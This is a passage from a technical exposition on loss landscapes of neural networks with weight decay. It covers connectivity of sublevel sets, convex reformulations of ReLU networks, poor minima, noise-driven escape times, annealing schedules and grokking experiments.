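With only two layers, the fit and the penalty both change in proportion to t², so the origin is either a saddle or the global minimum. Freeman and Bruna prove the stronger result that their theorem about connected sublevel sets in wide linear networks still holds with weight decay if there are only two layers.

Their proof uses the product M = W₂W₁ of the two weight matrices. For a given M, the smallest value of the penalty ½(|W₁|² + |W₂|²) is the sum of the singular values of M, which is convex in M. From any starting point, we first rebalance the two matrices, which lowers the penalty without changing M. We then move M in a straight line, keeping the matrices balanced. The fitting error is also convex in M, so the loss never rises above its value at the higher endpoint.

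The chain of three weights shows why this argument does not extend beyond two layers. Its smallest penalty is proportional to |p|^(2/3), which is not convex, whereas for two weights it is proportional to |p|, which is convex. Freeman and Bruna conjecture that deeper networks need a different kind of penalty.

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* proves that, for tree tensor networks, every minimum-norm local minimum of the unpenalized loss is global. This does not imply that weight decay removes poor minima, because the three-weight chain is a tree tensor network whose origin is a minimum-norm saddle, and adding the penalty turns that saddle into a poor minimum.

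### Why the free moves now have a price

The proofs for wide two-layer networks relied on moves that did not change the loss. With weight decay, several of them do:

- An idle neuron can no longer point anywhere for free. If its output weight is zero, its input weights still cost (β/2)|w|², so only a neuron with all its weights at zero is truly idle.
- Shifting one neuron's load onto others can require large output weights of opposite signs, which raise the penalty.
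- N neurons with linearly independent output lists can still fit any targets, but a global minimum must also fit them with small weights, and that requires particular input directions.

Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci (2020), in *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, avoid these problems with a convex problem that Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen had introduced. A ReLU neuron is active on some of the N samples and inactive on the rest, and only finitely many such patterns are possible. While a neuron keeps its pattern, its contribution depends linearly on the vector v = |a|w. The cheapest way to produce a given v is to make |a| and |w| equal, and the penalty is then β|v|. Training therefore amounts to choosing one vector v for each pattern and each sign of the output weight, so as to minimise

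(error on the samples) + β · (sum of the lengths of the vectors)

Each v must stay in the cone of weights that produce its pattern. If the error is convex in the outputs, the whole problem is convex. Two neurons with the same pattern and sign can merge into one, because the length of v₁ + v₂ is at most the sum of the two lengths.

The number of patterns can be enormous, but an optimal network does not have to use them all. Any set of contributions gives N outputs and one total penalty, so by Carathéodory's theorem at most N + 1 active neurons can reproduce the same outputs and penalty. Wang and colleagues use this to build a path to a global minimum. They first reduce the network to N + 1 active neurons at constant loss, then place an optimal network in the idle neurons. They gradually replace the old network with the optimal one by multiplying the old weights by √(1 − s) and the new ones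 by √s as s runs from 0 to 1. The outputs and the penalty both change linearly with s, so the loss never rises.

This needs N + 1 + m* neurons, where m* is the size of the smallest optimal network and is at most N + 1. Every poor minimum then has depth zero. *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality* lowers the requirement to N + 1 for networks with one output. At that width, every starting point has a path to every global minimum along which the loss never increases, so all sublevel sets are connected. For c outputs, a width of Nc + 1 is enough. With 60,000 images and ten classes, this is 600,001 neurons, whereas 60,000 are enough without weight decay.

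### Two neurons that weight decay traps

N neurons can be too few, as in this small example. The network has biases, the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, and the penalty is (β/2)(a² + w² + b²) per neuron with β = 0.1. *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality* uses two samples, x = √3 and x = −√3, both with target 1. A network with a single flat neuron (w = 0), which gives the same output everywhere, is then as good as one with a pair of sloping neurons that each fit one sample.

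At width one, the flat neuron is the only solution. At width two, the global minima form separate pieces, because the flat neuron can split into two flat ones but cannot turn into the sloping pair without raising the loss. At width three, the global minima are all connected.

Now move the inputs slightly closer together, to 1.7 and −1.7. The flat neuron becomes cheaper than the pair, so the pair is now a poor minimum:

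| Two-neuron network | Output at x = 1.7 | Output at x = −1.7 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat neuron (global minimum) | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.0975 |
| Sloping pair (poor minimum) | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.0988 |
| Lowest pass between them | 0.942 | 0.949 | 0.1057 |

To leave the pair, one neuron has to start responding to the other neuron's sample. At that point its direction fits its own sample poorly, so it needs larger weights to produce the same output. The larger weights increase the weight decay penalty, which gives the poor minimum a depth of about 0.007. Without weight decay the depth would be zero, since the network has as many neurons as samples. A third neuron removes the trap, because it can grow from zero into the flat neuron while the pair shrinks.

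The penalty can also lower barriers. In the earlier one-neuron example with samples at 1 and −1, adding (β/2)(w² + a²) reduces the depth of the poor minimum from ½ to ½(1 − β)² for β below 1. The depth shrinks because the penalty raises the loss at the minimum but not at the pass, where the weights are zero.

*Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (Eshima and Yamada, 2026) compares the loss landscapes with and without an ℓ2 penalty for networks with one input and no biases. When the number of neurons m is large enough, the set of global minima has dimension 2m − 2 without the penalty and m − 2 with it. The penalty also makes the set bounded but hardly changes its connectivity. For three neurons and samples at 1 and −1, the penalty shrinks a four-dimensional set to a closed loop, along which two neurons can swap places with the help of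 the third.

### Reaching the smallest weights

A non-increasing path exists at width N + 1, but training may need far more neurons to find a global minimum of the penalised loss. In *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025) divide the parameter space into regions within which each neuron keeps its activity pattern and the sign of its output weight. They prove that nearly all regions contain a global minimum and no poor minimum if the width is of order min(Nⁿ, 2ᴺ), up to a logarithmic factor. Without a penalty, a width of order N/n is enough to make regions with poor stationary points rare.

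In experiments on random data, the share of regions with a global minimum approached 1 only when the width exceeded the number of possible neuron patterns. For 20 samples with five inputs, there are 20,144 patterns, but 21 neurons are enough to guarantee a path. The theorem and this measurement give every region equal weight, although some regions are much larger than others. With Gaussian starting weights, the landscape looked better at moderate widths for some kinds of data.

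The large width is unavoidable when the inputs are orthogonal. At a global minimum, the network then uses one direction for all the positive targets and another for all the negative ones. Gradient flow never changes which samples a neuron is active on, so some neuron must start with the right activation pattern. Boursier and colleagues prove that the chance of reaching a global minimum is at most m/2^k, where m is the number of neurons and k is the larger of the numbers of positive and negative targets. With 20 of each and 1,000 neurons, the chance is below 0.1%.

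These runs can still fit the data, but they don't find the smallest weights that do so. For example, suppose the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have target 1. One neuron that is active on both inputs can fit them with a penalty of about 1.41β, while two neurons that each fit one input have a total penalty of 2β. If β is small, both networks have almost the same error.

Small starting weights cause another failure at any width. For a family of data sets with as many samples as inputs, Boursier and colleagues prove that all active neurons usually align in one direction, even though a network with two directions would have smaller weights. The end point is usually a saddle because neurons that have shrunk to zero could grow again in a better direction, but gradient flow does not regrow them.

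### The escape law

Noise gives training a way over a barrier. The standard model is Langevin dynamics, in which the parameters follow gradient flow and also receive random kicks of equal strength in all directions. The strength of the kicks defines a temperature T. When T is much smaller than the depth, the average time to escape from a minimum is

time ≈ C · exp(depth / T)

A depth of 0.5 at T = 0.05 gives an exponential factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Halving the temperature raises it to e²⁰, or about 5 × 10⁸.

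The constant C depends on the curvature of the loss. With one parameter, it is 2π divided by the square root of the product of the curvature at the minimum and the absolute curvature at the pass. For the tilted double well f(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.3x at T = 0.1, escape from the poor minimum takes about 1,550 units of time on average. The return from the global minimum takes about 560,000 because the barrier is 1.32 high instead of 0.72. In the long run, the process spends more than 99% of its time on the global minimum's side of the barrier.

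To find the temperature of SGD, suppose the gradient of a single sample varies around the average gradient with variance σ². A step with learning rate η and batch size B then adds noise of variance η²σ²/B. One unit of time contains 1/η steps, so the noise adds variance ησ²/B per unit of time. Langevin dynamics at temperature T adds 2T, so the two match when

T = ησ² / (2B)

Doubling the batch size or halving the learning rate halves the temperature, which squares the exponential factor.

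### How slowly the noise must fade

A high temperature makes escape quick but keeps the parameters from settling, so simulated annealing starts hot and cools. Hajek's 1988 theorem gives the exact condition for this to work when the number of states is finite. Let D be the depth of the deepest local minimum that is not global, and let T(t) be the temperature at step t, which falls to zero. Suppose that whenever one state can be reached from another without exceeding a given height, the return is also possible without exceeding it. Then the probability of being at a global minimum tends to 1 exactly when the sum of exp(−D/T(t)) over all steps is infinite.

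Each term of the sum is roughly the chance of escaping from the deepest trap at that step. If the sum is finite, the search may stay trapped forever. For the schedule T(t) = c/ln t, the terms equal t^(−D/c), so the sum is infinite exactly when c is at least D.

With D = 0.72, as in the tilted double well, cooling this slowly takes about 1.7 million steps to reach T = 0.05 and about 3 × 10¹² to reach T = 0.025. Ordinary training lowers its learning rate much faster, so it has no such guarantee if deep minima exist. However, the theorem covers the worst start and the deepest trap, and a typical run may never encounter either.

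### Timing the escape from a trap

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) tests the escape law on traps that weight decay creates. Ersoy and Wiesner propose that grokking, a sudden improvement on new examples long after the training error has levelled off, can happen when SGD noise finally carries a network over a barrier.

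Ersoy and Wiesner used a three-layer linear network with ten neurons in each hidden layer and 170 parameters. The data contain two features, with strengths 0.9 and 0.8. For each feature, the loss has the same form as for the three-weight chain, so zero and non-zero solutions can coexist. The penalty strength β controls the barrier. The network loses the weaker feature when trained at β = 0.361 and both features at β = 0.43. Ersoy and Wiesner then lowered β to 0.32 and continued training with a learning rate of 0.08 and batches of 64 samples.

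| Start | Time to learn both features |
|---|---|
| Random weights | about 10 epochs |
| Only the stronger feature present | about 5,500 epochs |
| Neither feature present | more than 10,000 epochs |

To test the escape law, they started from the network with one feature and measured escape times for five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005, with 50 runs each. The logarithm of the escape time rose almost linearly with B/η (R² = 0.991), as the law predicts. The slope gave an effective barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05, but they calculate that the lowest pass is about 0.003 above the trap, about 50 times lower.

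Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the gap to the other directions in the 170-dimensional space. In high dimensions, the escape time also depends on how the curvatures at the pass compare with those at the minimum. But the curvatures affect only the constant C, which shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. They can't explain the gap, because the barrier estimate comes from the slope.

The calculated pass is also doubtful. With β = 0.32 and a feature strength of 0.8, the paper's formula for the loss gives a barrier of about 0.028, not 0.003. It also gives a loss of 0.340 for the solution with the weaker feature and 0.320 for the one without it, so the escape would raise the loss overall. By this formula, learning the weaker feature lowers the loss only when β is below about 0.295.

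Two features of the measurement could inflate the estimate of 0.15. The temperature scale comes from the total noise over all parameters, which may be much larger than the noise along the escape route, and overestimating the temperature overestimates the barrier by the same factor. Time was also measured in epochs, and a tenfold smaller learning rate needs about ten times as many epochs to cover the same distance even where there is no barrier. The experiment shows that escape slows sharply as the learning rate falls, but it does not give a reliable height for the barrier.

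Another experiment comes closer to ordinary grokking. The network trained on only 25 samples with β = 0.0025, and after about 1,500 epochs its test error fell abruptly towards its training error. Noise is an unlikely cause, because the formula gives a barrier of only about 10⁻⁸ at this penalty, and the batch size of 64 exceeds the 25 samples, so each step probably used all of them. A slow departure from a flat region like those in deep linear networks would produce the same delay.

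### Measuring the highest barrier with two coupled runs

Li, Tao and Wang (*Landscape Classification Through Coupling Method*, 2023) use noise to estimate the depth of the deepest poor minimum. Searches for paths between trained networks can miss this minimum. They call its depth the "essential barrier height" H, which is the greatest climb needed to reach the global minimum from any local minimum and equals D in Hajek's theorem.

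The method runs two copies of Langevin dynamics from different points. While the copies are far apart, each receives the mirror image of the other's noise, which helps them meet. In a single convex valley, the rate at which pairs meet stays at or above a fixed value however weak the noise is. If there are several valleys, the copies may be in different ones, and the rate falls like exp(−H/T) as the noise temperature T decreases. Measuring the rate at several temperatures and extrapolating to zero temperature gives H.

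The method gave a barrier of 0.809 for the double well x⁴ − 2x² + 0.2x, where the exact value is 0.808. For three interacting particles in the same double well, it gave barriers of 0.87 and 0.98 at two interaction strengths, where the true values are 0.90 and 0.99.

They then applied it to ReLU networks with two hidden layers, which had to learn the function x₁² + x₂² from 100 samples:

| Neurons in the hidden layers | Parameters | Estimated barrier |
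|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 31 | much larger than in the other two |
| 10 and 10 | 151 | low |
| 20 and 20 | 501 | low |

The smallest network sometimes ended in a poor minimum when trained from a random start, while the larger two always reached a good fit. Both larger networks have more parameters than samples, but each of their layers has far fewer than the 100 neurons that the theorems about wide layers require.

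The theory behind the method does not strictly cover these networks. It assumes a smooth loss that has finitely many isolated minima and grows in every direction, and the loss of a ReLU network without weight decay has none of these properties. The estimates are therefore better evidence for the ordering of the networks than for the exact height of any barrier. They also concern Langevin noise, which differs from the noise in SGD.

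### When the noise is not uniform

The escape law assumes Gaussian noise of the same strength everywhere. In 2019, Umut Şimşekli and colleagues argued that the gradient noise in deep networks is better described by a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large kicks are much more common. A single kick can then carry the parameters out of a valley without a gradual climb. For weak noise of this kind, the escape time grows like (width of the valley / noise scale)^α, with no dependence on the valley's depth. The exponent α is below 2 and measures how heavy the tails are.

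The two laws rank valleys differently. Under Gaussian noise, doubling a valley's depth squares its escape factor, so a factor of 22,000 becomes about 480 million. The same change hardly affects escape under heavy-tailed noise. Doubling the width at the same depth multiplies the escape time by about 2.8 under heavy-tailed noise with α = 1.5, and by 4 under Gaussian noise with one parameter. Under heavy-tailed noise, training should therefore favour wide valleys, even shallow ones.

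It is unclear how often real training is in this regime. Abhishek Panigrahi and colleagues reported in 2019 that the noise looked Gaussian for batches of 256 or more, at least early in training. With a finite training set, the noise at any given point is also bounded, so its tails cannot be heavy at every scale.

Even without heavy tails, the strength of SGD noise varies across parameter space. With squared error, each sample's gradient is proportional to its error, so the noise weakens as the loss falls. Ersoy and Wiesner cite a result by Takashi Mori and colleagues that the relevant barrier is then a difference in the logarithm of the loss. If the temperature at each point is kL for some constant k, the exponent (depth / T) becomes (1/k) · ln(loss at the pass / loss at the minimum). For example, escape from a minimum with loss 2 over a pass with loss 2.5 depends on the ratio 1.25. Multiplying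 all the targets by 10 makes the valley 100 times as deep but leaves this ratio unchanged.

Large-deviation theory, which estimates the probability of rare events, covers more general noise. Waïss Azizian and colleagues used it in 2024 to describe where SGD with a constant learning rate spends its time in the long run. The learning rate acts as the temperature, but an "energy" that depends on both the loss and the noise replaces the loss, so the point with the lowest energy need not be the global minimum of the loss. In 2025 they showed that the time to reach a global minimum grows exponentially with E/η, where E is the energy of the obstacles on the way and η is the learning rate.

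In the one-neuron example with samples at 1 and −1, both samples have zero gradient at the poor minimum, so SGD noise vanishes there and a run that reaches this point never leaves. Langevin noise would eventually move the network out of this minimum, because its depth is only 0.5.
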